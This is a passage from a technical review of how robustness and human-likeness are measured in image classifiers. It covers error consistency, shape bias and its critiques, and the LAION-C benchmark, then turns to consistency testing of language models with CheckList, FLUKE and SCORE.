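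### How much of a ranking is chance

Two models can have different error consistency scores just because of which pictures happened to be in the test. Klein and colleagues measured this uncertainty with the bootstrap. From a test of 400 pictures, a computer draws 400 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times. The range of the middle 95 percent of the recalculated scores is the 95 percent confidence interval.

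In simulations with a true error consistency of 0.5, the interval at 400 pictures was about 0.2 wide. This is roughly the gap between people and ordinary networks on the benchmark, where people average 0.43 with each other and a standard ResNet-50 averages 0.21 with them. Single conditions of the benchmark have between 160 and 640 pictures, and halving the interval's width takes about four times as many. The interval is wider for very accurate classifiers. One with 95 percent accuracy makes only 20 errors in 400 pictures, so a few pictures can change its score considerably. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, which would still leave an interval of about 0.13 in the simulated case.

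A score for the whole benchmark is more reliable because it averages over many conditions and several people. In a bootstrap of the entire calculation for the 52 models in the 2021 comparison, people still agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them. The order of the models was less certain because each model's interval overlapped its neighbours'.

To test how stable the ranking was, the team compared it with the rankings from 10,000 resampled versions of the data. They used Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.88, so about 94 percent of pairs kept their order and 6 percent swapped. (The paper gives 88 percent, but that is the difference between the two shares.) With 52 models, about 80 of the 1,326 pairs swapped in a typical resample, presumably most of them pairs with similar scores.

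Model rankings also differ between the benchmark's datasets. Models that did well on cue-conflict images tended to do well on stylised pictures (rank correlation 0.72) but worse on low-contrast pictures (−0.45). The overall ranking therefore depends on which alterations the designers included, and testing more pictures of each kind would not remove that dependence.

Brain-Score uses the same human answers but does not store the models' answers, so Klein and colleagues could not resample them and instead used their copying model to simulate answers for the top 30 models. They assumed that each model's accuracy was in the middle of the range its score allowed. A version of CLIP remained first, but any other model in the top ten could have been second. The widths of the uncertainty intervals from this simulation depend on the assumed accuracies.

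One model can be more human-like than another even if their intervals overlap. Both are tested on the same pictures and compared with the same people, so an unusual set of pictures tends to move both scores in the same direction. An evaluator can resample the same pictures for both models and calculate an interval for the difference, which will often be narrower than the separate intervals suggest. This would be especially useful for interventions. Gavrikov and colleagues found rises in error consistency of between 0.04 and 0.06 after adversarial training, and an interval for each rise would show which are reliable.

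The bootstrap also leaves out variation between observers and between training runs. It resamples trials but keeps the same trained networks and the same observers, of whom there were only four for most of the datasets.

### Mild and severe distortions give different rankings

Averaging over all strengths of a distortion mixes easy pictures with hard ones. The strength settings can't be used to separate them, because blur width and contrast level have no common scale. Xu and colleagues built a common scale from human performance. For each of 65 conditions from the model-vs-human benchmark, where a condition is a single distortion at a single strength, they measured how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted pictures.

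Their score is an effect size called Glass's delta, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the reference group:

difficulty score = (average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation of logits on undistorted pictures

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the differences between accuracies close to 100 percent. On undistorted pictures, people's logits had a mean of 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89 percent) and a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone recognises 80 percent of the pictures in a condition, the logit is 1.39 and the score is (1.39 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −2.7. At 50 percent, the logit is 0 and the score is −7.6.

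A clustering method then sorted the conditions into four groups, which the team called reference, near, far and extreme. They excluded the extreme group from the model comparisons because people were only guessing in those conditions. The groups reflect difficulty for people, so a blurred condition and a high-pass condition can fall in the same group even if they look nothing alike. Human errors support this grouping, because how people's wrong answers were distributed over the classes depended more on difficulty than on the type of distortion (an effect size of 0.60 against 0.16).

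The team ranked 31 models by their agreement with people in the near and far groups, using error consistency and misclassification agreement relative to human agreement. In the near group, where distortions were mild, vision-language models and convolutional networks agreed with people better than vision transformers did. In the far group, where distortions were severe, vision-language models and transformers agreed with people better than convolutional networks, whose error consistency fell almost to zero under strong blur and noise. (The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and results both give the order reported here.) Whether convolutional networks or transformers appear to make more human-like errors therefore depends on how severe the test distortions are.

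Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions leave both texture and shape partly intact, so a network that relies on texture can often reach the same answer as a person who relies on shape. Severe distortions remove the fine texture, leaving such a network little information to use.

Differences in accuracy could produce much the same reversal. Suppose people and a convolutional network each recognise 80 percent of the mildly distorted pictures, and a transformer recognises 95 percent. The convolutional network could then reach an error consistency of 1 with a typical person, but the transformer could reach only 0.35. If people recognise 50 percent of the severely distorted pictures, the transformer 40 percent and the convolutional network 10 percent, the limits become 0.80 for the transformer and 0.20 for the convolutional network. These accuracies are invented, and the limit does not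 apply to misclassification agreement, which makes up half of the team's score. Comparing models with similar accuracy within each group would show how much of the reversal remains.

The three families also differ in more than architecture. The vision-language models learned from captioned pictures, and one of the nine models classed as transformers, EfficientNet, is a convolutional network with a larger training set than most of the others. The reversal is good evidence that difficulty affects rankings, but weaker evidence about what transformers do differently. It is also a reason to test any intervention at several levels of difficulty, since a gain under light blur may not carry over to heavy blur.

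### Generative classifiers and the size of the picture

The way a model receives pictures can matter as much as the choice of pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used three image generators as classifiers and compared them with people on the model-vs-human benchmark. With Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the procedure adds noise to a picture and has the generator restore it once for each category, guided by a caption such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer is the category whose restored picture is closest to the original. The third, Parti, directly calculates how probable the picture is given each caption.

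Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti all had a shape bias of between 92 and 99 percent, the same range as individual people. Imagen also had an error consistency of 0.31 with people, the highest of any model at the time. Jaini and colleagues concluded that generative classifiers were among the leading models of how people recognise objects. However, Stable Diffusion (0.26) and Parti (0.23) had lower error consistency with people than CLIP (0.28), which is not a generator.

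The team suspected that the noise used to train Imagen and Stable Diffusion makes them rely on coarse structure, so they trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21 to 57 percent and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.24. When they added the noise to the test pictures too, shape bias rose further to 78 percent, but error consistency fell to 0.18 and accuracy dropped from 57 to 43 percent. Judged by shape bias alone, the model would have looked more human-like with noise in the test pictures.

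Even the captions used to test CLIP affected its scores. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with captions for each category. With one caption per category, its shape bias was 80 percent and its accuracy was 55 percent. With 80 differently worded captions per category, its shape bias fell to 57 percent and its accuracy rose to 71 percent.

Wolff and colleagues proposed another explanation for Imagen's result. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, whereas most of the other models receive 224 × 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. The team changed only the input to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an openly available CLIP model, by either blurring each picture or shrinking it to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarging it again. They also optimised a filter to maximise error consistency.

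| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original input | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk input | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred input | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, optimised filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Shrinking the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's. The best blur, 2.5 pixels wide, closed half the gap that remained between Imagen and people. Blurring also raised the scores of almost every other model tested. With a somewhat stronger blur and no extra training, an ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80, slightly above the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained and tested with noise.

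Generative training is therefore not necessary for scores like Imagen's. Whether it contributed to them is still open, because Imagen's base model works only with small pictures and nobody can easily test it at full size. Shrinking cannot explain the shape bias of the other two generators, which is above 90 percent even though Parti receives pictures of 256 × 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion 512 × 512. Their unremarkable error consistency, however, is what we would expect if the shrinking explanation were right. The best evidence that generative training has an effect of its own remains the experiment by Chang Ortega and colleagues, who kept the architecture fixed and varied the training goal.

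The conclusion of the blurring experiment also depends on the measure. As the blur got stronger, shape bias kept rising, while error consistency rose to a peak and then fell. Tuning the blur to maximise shape bias would therefore go past the point where the model's errors are most human-like.

### Does human-like behaviour cost accuracy?

Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average. Wolff and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because a model that is right where people are wrong cannot share their errors. To measure this trade-off, they calculated the highest error consistency that any set of answers could achieve at each level of accuracy. They call the resulting curve the benchmark's Pareto frontier, meaning that no classifier on it could improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

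The calculation treats each condition separately. For every possible number of correct answers, it finds which pictures a classifier should get right to agree as closely as possible with the people tested. If those people are equally accurate, these are the pictures that most of them recognised.

Suppose three people each recognise six of ten pictures. All three recognise the same four, each pair recognises one more that the third person misses, and nobody recognises the last three. The error consistency between any two of them is 0.58. The table gives the highest error consistency a classifier can reach with these people as it recognises more of the pictures.

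| Pictures the classifier gets right | Accuracy | Error consistency with each person |
|---|---|---|
| The seven that at least two people recognised | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| Those seven and one that nobody recognised | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Those seven and two that nobody recognised | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| All ten | 1.0 | 0 |

On the real benchmark, the highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of about 0.67. As in the example, this is higher than people's agreement with each other, because the ideal classifier follows the majority and avoids individual slips. A model below that accuracy can improve both its accuracy and its error consistency. Above it, the two goals conflict, and the highest possible error consistency falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

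The frontier allows a model to be as accurate as OpenCLIP without blur and more consistent with people than OpenCLIP with blur. It therefore does not show that OpenCLIP had to lose accuracy to become more consistent. For example, a classifier could get every picture right in a third of the conditions and give the ideal answers in the rest. Its accuracy would be about 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.67) = 0.78, the same as OpenCLIP's without blur. Its error consistency would be zero where it gets every picture right and about 0.67 elsewhere, for an average of roughly 0.45, well above the blurred model's 0.37. OpenCLIP's loss of accuracy came from blurring in particular, which removes details that the model could use.

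No real model is likely to get close to the frontier, because the ideal answers depend on exactly which pictures a few people missed, including any they missed by blinking or clicking on the wrong category. A model that agreed with people as well as they agree with each other (0.43) would still be far below the maximum.

### More human-like, or just a similar view?

The people in the benchmark saw small pictures for 200 milliseconds. At that exposure, the eye and the early stages of visual processing lose much of the fine detail, while a network receives every pixel. Wolff and colleagues compared their blur with published measurements of human contrast sensitivity, which describe how faint a pattern of stripes can be before people stop seeing it. Sensitivity depends on how fine the stripes are and how briefly they appear. For a 200-millisecond exposure, the blur that best matches human sensitivity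 is about 2.5 pixels wide, the same width as the blur with the highest error consistency.

This match is important because the team chose the blur using the same human answers that it reports scores on. This objection applies even more strongly to the optimised filter, which has 12,544 adjustable values that the team fitted to fewer than 12,000 pictures, with none held out for testing. The team restricted the filter to smooth patterns to limit overfitting. A filter taken directly from the human sensitivity curve, which does not depend on the benchmark's answers, reached 0.365, so overfitting cannot explain most of the gain.

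Whether the blurred model is more human-like depends on whether the blur counts as part of the model. Loss of detail is a real part of human vision, so including it makes a better model for a scientist who wants to predict what people recognise at a glance. But the network that receives the blurred images has not changed. The experiment suggests that part of the gap measured earlier came from giving networks details that people could not see.

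That makes the blurred model a useful baseline. If a new training method raises error consistency from 0.28 to 0.33, it improves it less than adding a blur does, and the blur takes one line of code. Training on blurred pictures is not equivalent to adding the blur, because it can make a network better at recognising blurred objects and so change its errors in other ways. Wolff and colleagues note that networks that Jang and Tong trained on blurred pictures in 2024 had an error consistency well below 0.2.

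If blurring works because it matches what people could see, the best blur should change with the viewing conditions. People who saw the same pictures at twice the size could make out finer details, so the best blur should be about half as wide. Longer exposures should also require less blur. Wolff and colleagues did not test them because people would make fewer errors, more of those errors would be random slips, and people would have time to move their eyes around the picture. The human data from LAION-C, Li and colleagues' test set of artificial distortions, would avoid the shortage of errors, because observers misclassified about half of the pictures even with two and a half seconds for each.

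Two benchmarks that use the same pictures can also disagree because they process the input differently. Brain-Score presents every picture at a standard visual size, so it adds a grey border to the model-vs-human pictures. The object then takes up fewer pixels, and the model receives less detail. As a result, a model's error consistency on Brain-Score does not match its score on the original benchmark.

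### When a test stops being unfamiliar

Li and colleagues claim that ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar to web-trained models. To support this, they used CLIP features to measure how much the test images differ from a large web collection. ImageNet-C had a Fréchet inception distance of about 40 and LAION-C about 70, where a higher value means a larger difference.

Models also do much worse on LAION-C, which could be because its distortions are unfamiliar or because they destroy more information. To check, the team trained a large transformer on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45 to 81 percent on mosaics and from 51 to 94 percent on pictures broken into vertical lines, but hardly changed on undistorted pictures. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the distortions being unfamiliar. The experiment also gives an idea of how much a model could gain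 on ImageNet-C just from having similar distortions in its training data.

Data augmentation raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun and colleagues, which found that augmentations did well on ImageNet-C because they resembled its corruptions. A team that adds noise to its training pictures and then tests on noisy pictures learns little about how its model will handle anything else.

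Changing the test set also changes how models rank. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the ImageNet-C and LAION-C rankings was 0.66, so about one pair in six changed order. Two medium-sized transformers with almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures (85.4 and 85.5 percent) scored 36 and 47 percent on LAION-C. The lower-scoring model had web-scale pretraining, but it also processes pictures in larger patches, which may have contributed to the gap.

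How models compare with people depends heavily on the distortion. The table compares people with EVA-G, a large transformer that had the highest average of the models tested.

| Distortion | Average person (% correct) | Best person (% correct) | EVA-G (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Bent vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
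| Light and dark checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Overlaid patches of other pictures | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best person was more accurate, averaging 64 percent against EVA-G's 58 percent, so a test set with only those three would have supported the opposite conclusion. The "best person" is also a composite. Each of the 19 observers saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2 percent figure averages the top scores of different people, each the best of about six observers.

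Some of the models' advantage may come from using the background rather than recognising the object. The overlaid patches cover about 66 percent of the object at the lowest strength and 92 percent at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that the best models identify some pictures from what remains of the background. Background cues help when fish appear in water and birds in the sky, but they would be much less useful for finding a partly hidden object in an unusual place.

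The team also calculated error consistency between models and people, which reached about 0.4 at most. This was similar to the values on the older benchmark, and the team took this as a sign that models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But the two sets of values are hard to compare. Each LAION-C picture has only one human answer, so agreement between people can't be measured. The team also pooled everyone's answers, and mixing easy pictures with hard ones can raise error consistency. Large differences in accuracy lower it. On the checkerboard pictures, EVA-G was right 97 percent of the time and the average person 53 percent, so error consistency could not have exceeded about 0.06 even if people had also made every one of EVA-G's errors.

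## Whether shape bias measures what it claims to measure

Adversarial training, the developmental diet and blurring the test pictures all raise shape bias. Whether that is an improvement depends on what shape bias measures and whether networks with more of it are more robust.

### Stylised training and the hope it raised

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that networks recognise objects mainly by shape. They used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures. In 1,200 of these, the shape and texture came from different classes. Among answers on those images that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time and ResNet-50's did so 22.1 percent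 of the time.

To see whether the training pictures were responsible, the team trained ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet that gave each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. This network had a shape bias of 81 percent. It was also more accurate than the standard network on almost every distortion the team tried except blur, although its training data included none of them.

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave an object's shape fairly intact, so a network that relies on shape should withstand them. Other researchers inferred that more shape bias brings more robustness, and some designed augmentations to increase shape bias.

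The ImageNet-C results in the paper's appendix already gave some reason for doubt. They cover four versions of ResNet-50, two of which were trained on both stylised and ordinary images. Kim, Lee and colleagues later measured the shape bias of those two in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026).

| Training pictures | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
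|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 0.81 | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both | 0.37 | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 0.23 | 76.7 | 73.8 |

The network with by far the strongest shape bias had the highest error. It kept a larger share of its accuracy on corrupted pictures because its clean accuracy was much lower, but it was no better at classifying them. The last network had nearly the same shape bias as the standard one and a lower error, so training on stylised pictures helped it in a way that its shape bias does not reflect. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports a similar reversal, in which a stylised-trained network returned to a texture bias of 79.7 percent after further training on ordinary photographs.

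### Testing shape bias against robustness

Stylised training makes texture useless, but it also makes the training pictures more varied, and either change could improve robustness. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separated the two effects with edge maps, line drawings that a computer extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding variety of style.

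The team trained versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes. They trained every version except the ordinary one first on the pictures in the table, then on those pictures together with ordinary photographs. All versions reached about 87 percent clean accuracy, so clean accuracy cannot explain the differences. The shape and texture columns show answers to 100 cue-conflict images.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) |
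|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the ordinary one. Taking styles from other training photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylisation helps because it is a strong form of data augmentation, and that the rise in shape bias is a by-product.

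Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, tested a much wider range of augmentations. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes for each of 39 augmentations, including blur, noise, weather effects, colour shifts, hidden regions and geometric distortions. They measured each network's shape bias and its accuracy on the 17 model-vs-human datasets, which they divided into five style datasets and twelve noise datasets.

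As shape bias rose, accuracy on the style group usually rose and accuracy on the noise group fell. These trends come from curves fitted through the networks' scores, with no correlations reported, so their strength is hard to judge.

The trend for style also follows partly from how the test is built. The style group includes the cue-conflict images, on which only the shape counts as correct, and the other four datasets remove or replace texture too. A network that answers by shape will tend to do well on all of them. The trend for noise is more informative, because relying on shape was supposed to protect against noise.

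An augmentation can still improve accuracy on both the noise and style groups. Compared with no augmentation, shifting the training pictures sideways raised accuracy from 43.0 to 46.8 percent on noise and from 28.9 to 33.2 percent on style. Some of this gain may come from longer training, since augmentation doubled the size of the training set.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 that were trained on the full ImageNet set, and shape bias was a poor guide to their robustness too. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary pictures. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the rest, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and stylised pictures, but not significantly with accuracy on corrupted pictures or under attack.

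### Problems with the ratio and the images

All of these tests used cue-conflict images, so the weak relationship between shape bias and robustness could also mean that the images or the score are poor measures of how networks use shape. The score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a model can get a perfect score while recognising hardly any shapes. A model that classifies 10 of the 1,200 cue-conflict images by shape, none by texture and the other 1,190 as unrelated classes has a shape bias of 10/(10 + 0), or 100 percent.

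A milder version of this problem occurs in Mummadi and colleagues' data. The network trained on edge maps named the shape more often than the one trained on stylised photographs (46 times against 34), but its shape bias is lower (0.75 against 0.94) because it also named the texture more often. The team counted shape answers, so they considered the edge-trained network more shape-biased. Their conclusion about robustness holds by either measure, since the most robust network has a shape bias of only 0.63.

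People's strong shape bias may partly reflect how hard the textures in the images are to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues, the participants identified 78 percent of the shapes but only 42 percent of the textures. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to answer by texture, and many still gave the shape. The team concluded that people find shape very difficult to ignore, but people who could not recognise the texture might have answered the same way.

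In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more of the picture. Some textures also contain shapes. The "bottle" texture, for example, is a picture of many bottles side by side.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting cues by weakening one cue and measuring how much accuracy a network kept. ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, but only 28 percent when they cut each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76 percent on the shuffled pictures. The team concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape (the shapes of an object's parts) rather than texture.

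However, shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this by comparing alterations that did similar damage. They used a fixed set of hand-designed image features to estimate how much each alteration blurred the differences between classes. With this correction, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy when texture was weaker, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

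However, the choice of alterations, rather than the matching, could explain much of the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the picture, and used a blur that preserves edges less well than Burgert and colleagues' filter. At the settings Jiang and colleagues chose for a pilot test, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under blur (64 percent) than under warping (72 percent). Matching the alterations by how much they lower human accuracy would be a useful check.

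### Cue decomposition

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues test a model on two altered versions of each picture, one that keeps mainly shape and one that keeps mainly texture.

1. For the shape version, an algorithm repeatedly spreads colour along edges but hardly at all across them, until surfaces are smooth and the outlines remain.
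2. For the texture version, an algorithm scatters 32 points over the picture and assigns every pixel to the nearest point. It then fills each of the resulting cells with a piece from a random place in the same picture.
3. The model classifies the original picture and both altered versions.

The team calculates two scores from the three accuracies:

shape bias = relative shape accuracy / (relative shape accuracy + relative texture accuracy)

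robustness score = (shape accuracy + texture accuracy) / (2 × original accuracy)

"Relative" means divided by the average over all the models compared. ResNet-101 classified 98.9 percent of the originals correctly, 32.6 percent of the shape versions and 84.8 percent of the texture versions. Its shape bias is 0.36 and its robustness score is (0.326 + 0.848) / (2 × 0.989) = 0.59. A model with a shape bias of 0.5 has a balance between shape and texture that is typical of the group, but it doesn't necessarily use both cues equally. Adding models to the group would change every model's shape bias.

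Heinert and colleagues compared these scores with the accuracy of 43 classifiers under five kinds of distortion. The rank correlation was 0.95 for the robustness score, 0.89 for accuracy on the shape versions alone, 0.79 for the older cue-conflict shape bias and 0.71 for the new shape bias. The new shape bias therefore predicted robustness less well than the measure it was meant to replace.

The robustness score predicts well, but it does not measure a preference for either cue. It averages results on two more kinds of altered picture, so it is effectively a small robustness test, and models that do well on one such test often do well on another. The fairly high correlation for cue-conflict shape bias does not justify the original inference either, because the 43 models differ in much more than shape bias, and the correlation largely disappeared in the studies that varied only the training.

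The best predictor of robustness also depends on the task. Heinert and colleagues tested 23 models for segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. On the two datasets they used, the new shape bias had correlations of 0.67 and 0.65 with robustness, compared with 0.47 and 0.48 for the robustness score.

The method assumes that the texture versions contain little shape. When a picture 224 pixels wide is divided into 32 cells, the cells average about 40 pixels across, large enough to contain an eye or a wheel. Burgert and colleagues would count these as local shape, so one team could attribute a behaviour to texture while the other attributes it to shape.

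### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, measures a model's sensitivity to shape and to texture separately. They chose ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as cheetahs. For the shape pictures, they blurred the inside of each object and drew the remaining contours as white lines on black. For the texture pictures, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them.

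The model ranks all the ImageNet classes for each picture, and its score depends on the position of the correct one:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct class)

If a model ranks the correct class first for one picture, second for another and 100th for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.50. A model can raise the ratio, but not its shape sensitivity, by getting worse at texture.

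The team tested 32 versions of ResNet-50 with both the old and the new measures, and the verdicts often differed.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| PRIME (random changes to colour, frequencies and geometry) | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Augmentation designed to raise shape bias | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
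| A1, a general-purpose recipe | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial training, largest ℓ2 limit | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The standard network looks strongly texture-biased on the cue-conflict images but about equally sensitive to both cues on the new ones. The augmentation designed to raise shape bias increased shape sensitivity, but all eight general-purpose recipes increased it more, although the ratio does not reflect this for A1. Of the 32 networks, the one with the largest ℓ2 limit had the highest cue-conflict shape bias but the lowest shape sensitivity.

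That last result conflicts with a finding by Gavrikov and colleagues that adversarial training made ResNet-18 better at recognising silhouettes and edge drawings. A model with low sensitivity to white contours on black may therefore not be poor at recognising shapes in general. Kim and colleagues had expected adversarial training to leave the balance between the cues unchanged, and they counted agreement with such expectations as evidence that their measure works, but this evidence is weak where the expectation is disputed.

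The results also depend on the choice of classes. When the team used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the shape-focused augmentations no longer had a significant effect on the balance between shape and texture, but adversarial training did. The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, and people found the shapes easier (99 percent correct, against 87 percent for the textures). Comparing two networks' sensitivity to shape is therefore safer than comparing one network's sensitivity to shape with its sensitivity to texture.

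Kim and colleagues found that both sensitivities rose with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but they did not test whether either predicts robustness. Geirhos and colleagues' appendix gives ImageNet-C errors for three of the same networks. Their shape sensitivities are 0.56, 0.68 and 0.73, and their errors are 76.7, 73.8 and 69.3 respectively. Error falls as shape sensitivity rises, but three closely related networks are far too few to establish a link. Higher shape sensitivity may even go with lower robustness to attacks, since strong adversarial training lowered shape sensitivity. Many of the 32 networks also appear among the 48 in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which covers corruptions, attacks and new domains, so researchers could test the link without training new networks.

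## Measuring robustness interventions in language models

A language model's answer to a question can change when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. Accuracy on a fixed list of questions does not measure this, so researchers ask each question in several wordings and compare the answers. They also check whether the safeguards that developers add have side effects, such as making a model refuse harmless requests.

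### CheckList and its successors

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. It is a method for testing a model through its inputs and outputs alone, as software engineers test programs. One of the systems they tested was Google's commercial sentiment model, which rates how positive or negative a text is. CheckList has three kinds of test:

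- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known answer. "I didn't love the food" is negative, but Google's model got 76.4 percent of such negated sentences wrong.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about flights should not alter its sentiment, but changes of place name altered the model's answer in 20.8 percent of cases.
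- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the rating more positive, but negative additions like this one raised it noticeably in 34.6 percent of cases.

Invariance and directional tests don't need correct answers, so a team can run them on any collection of tweets. However, a model that gives every text the same rating would pass both of the examples above and fail only the minimum functionality test.

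CheckList can also reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary accuracy scores. BERT and RoBERTa, two research models, scored 92.7 and 94.8 percent on a standard sentiment test. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8 percent of the time and RoBERTa 7.2 percent. Their high failure rates on neutral sentences (94.6 and 81.8 percent) are less informative because their training data contained only positive and negative examples.

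Developers must design CheckList's tests themselves, so they can miss weaknesses they did not think of. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model make small changes to existing test sentences, from misspellings to dialect. People then checked each change and whether it altered the correct answer. The effects depended on the task. Negation caused large losses in most tasks but not in finding names in a text, where changes in capitalisation did more harm.

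Their score gives more weight to losses by accurate models:

weighted change = (new score − original score) × log(original score) / log(100)

A fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent scores −9.8 and a fall from 50 to 40 percent scores −8.5, so the more accurate model looks less robust. Relative robustness, the ratio common in image research, ranks the two models the other way, because the first keeps 89 percent of its accuracy and the second keeps 80 percent.

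### Accuracy and consistency

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, gave openly available models the same questions many times. They varied the wording of the instructions, the order of the answer choices, or the random numbers that the model uses to generate text. Besides accuracy, they calculated a consistency rate:

consistency rate = average over questions of (matching pairs of answers / all pairs of answers)

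If a model answers a question ten times, choosing A seven times and C three times, 21 of the 45 pairs of answers match on A and three match on C, so the agreement rate is 24/45, or about 0.53. The rate is the same whether or not A is correct.

Reordering the answer choices greatly changed the measured gap between the 405-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, they could look nearly equal (70.5 and 69.5 percent) or far apart (75 and 63 percent). These figures appear to be the ends of each model's range, so the larger gap probably compares one model's best order with the other's worst. In each run, the team put every correct answer at the same letter, which exaggerates the effect of any preference for a letter. Ordinary tests spread the correct answers over the letters, so such preferences partly cancel out.

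Neither consistency nor accuracy can be reliably inferred from the other. When the order of choices changed, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both had a consistency rate of 76 percent, but the newer model's average accuracy was 9.6 points higher. The smallest Llama 3.1 model's accuracy varied by just 2.3 points over five random seeds, yet the model gave the same answer all five times to only 37.9 percent of the questions.

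Nalbandyan and colleagues argue that when two models are equally accurate, the one that repeats its mistakes is preferable. Such a model is more predictable, but its mistakes are harder to notice. A user who asks an inconsistent model the same question twice may get different answers and realise that at least one is wrong.

### Does robustness follow from task performance?

A model that has mastered a task should be able to do it however the question is worded. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, using nine models and 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from film reviews to graduate-level science. They put every question to each model in 24 configurations that varied the wording, worked examples, randomness and irrelevant characters. They counted a question as robust only if all 24 answers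 agreed.

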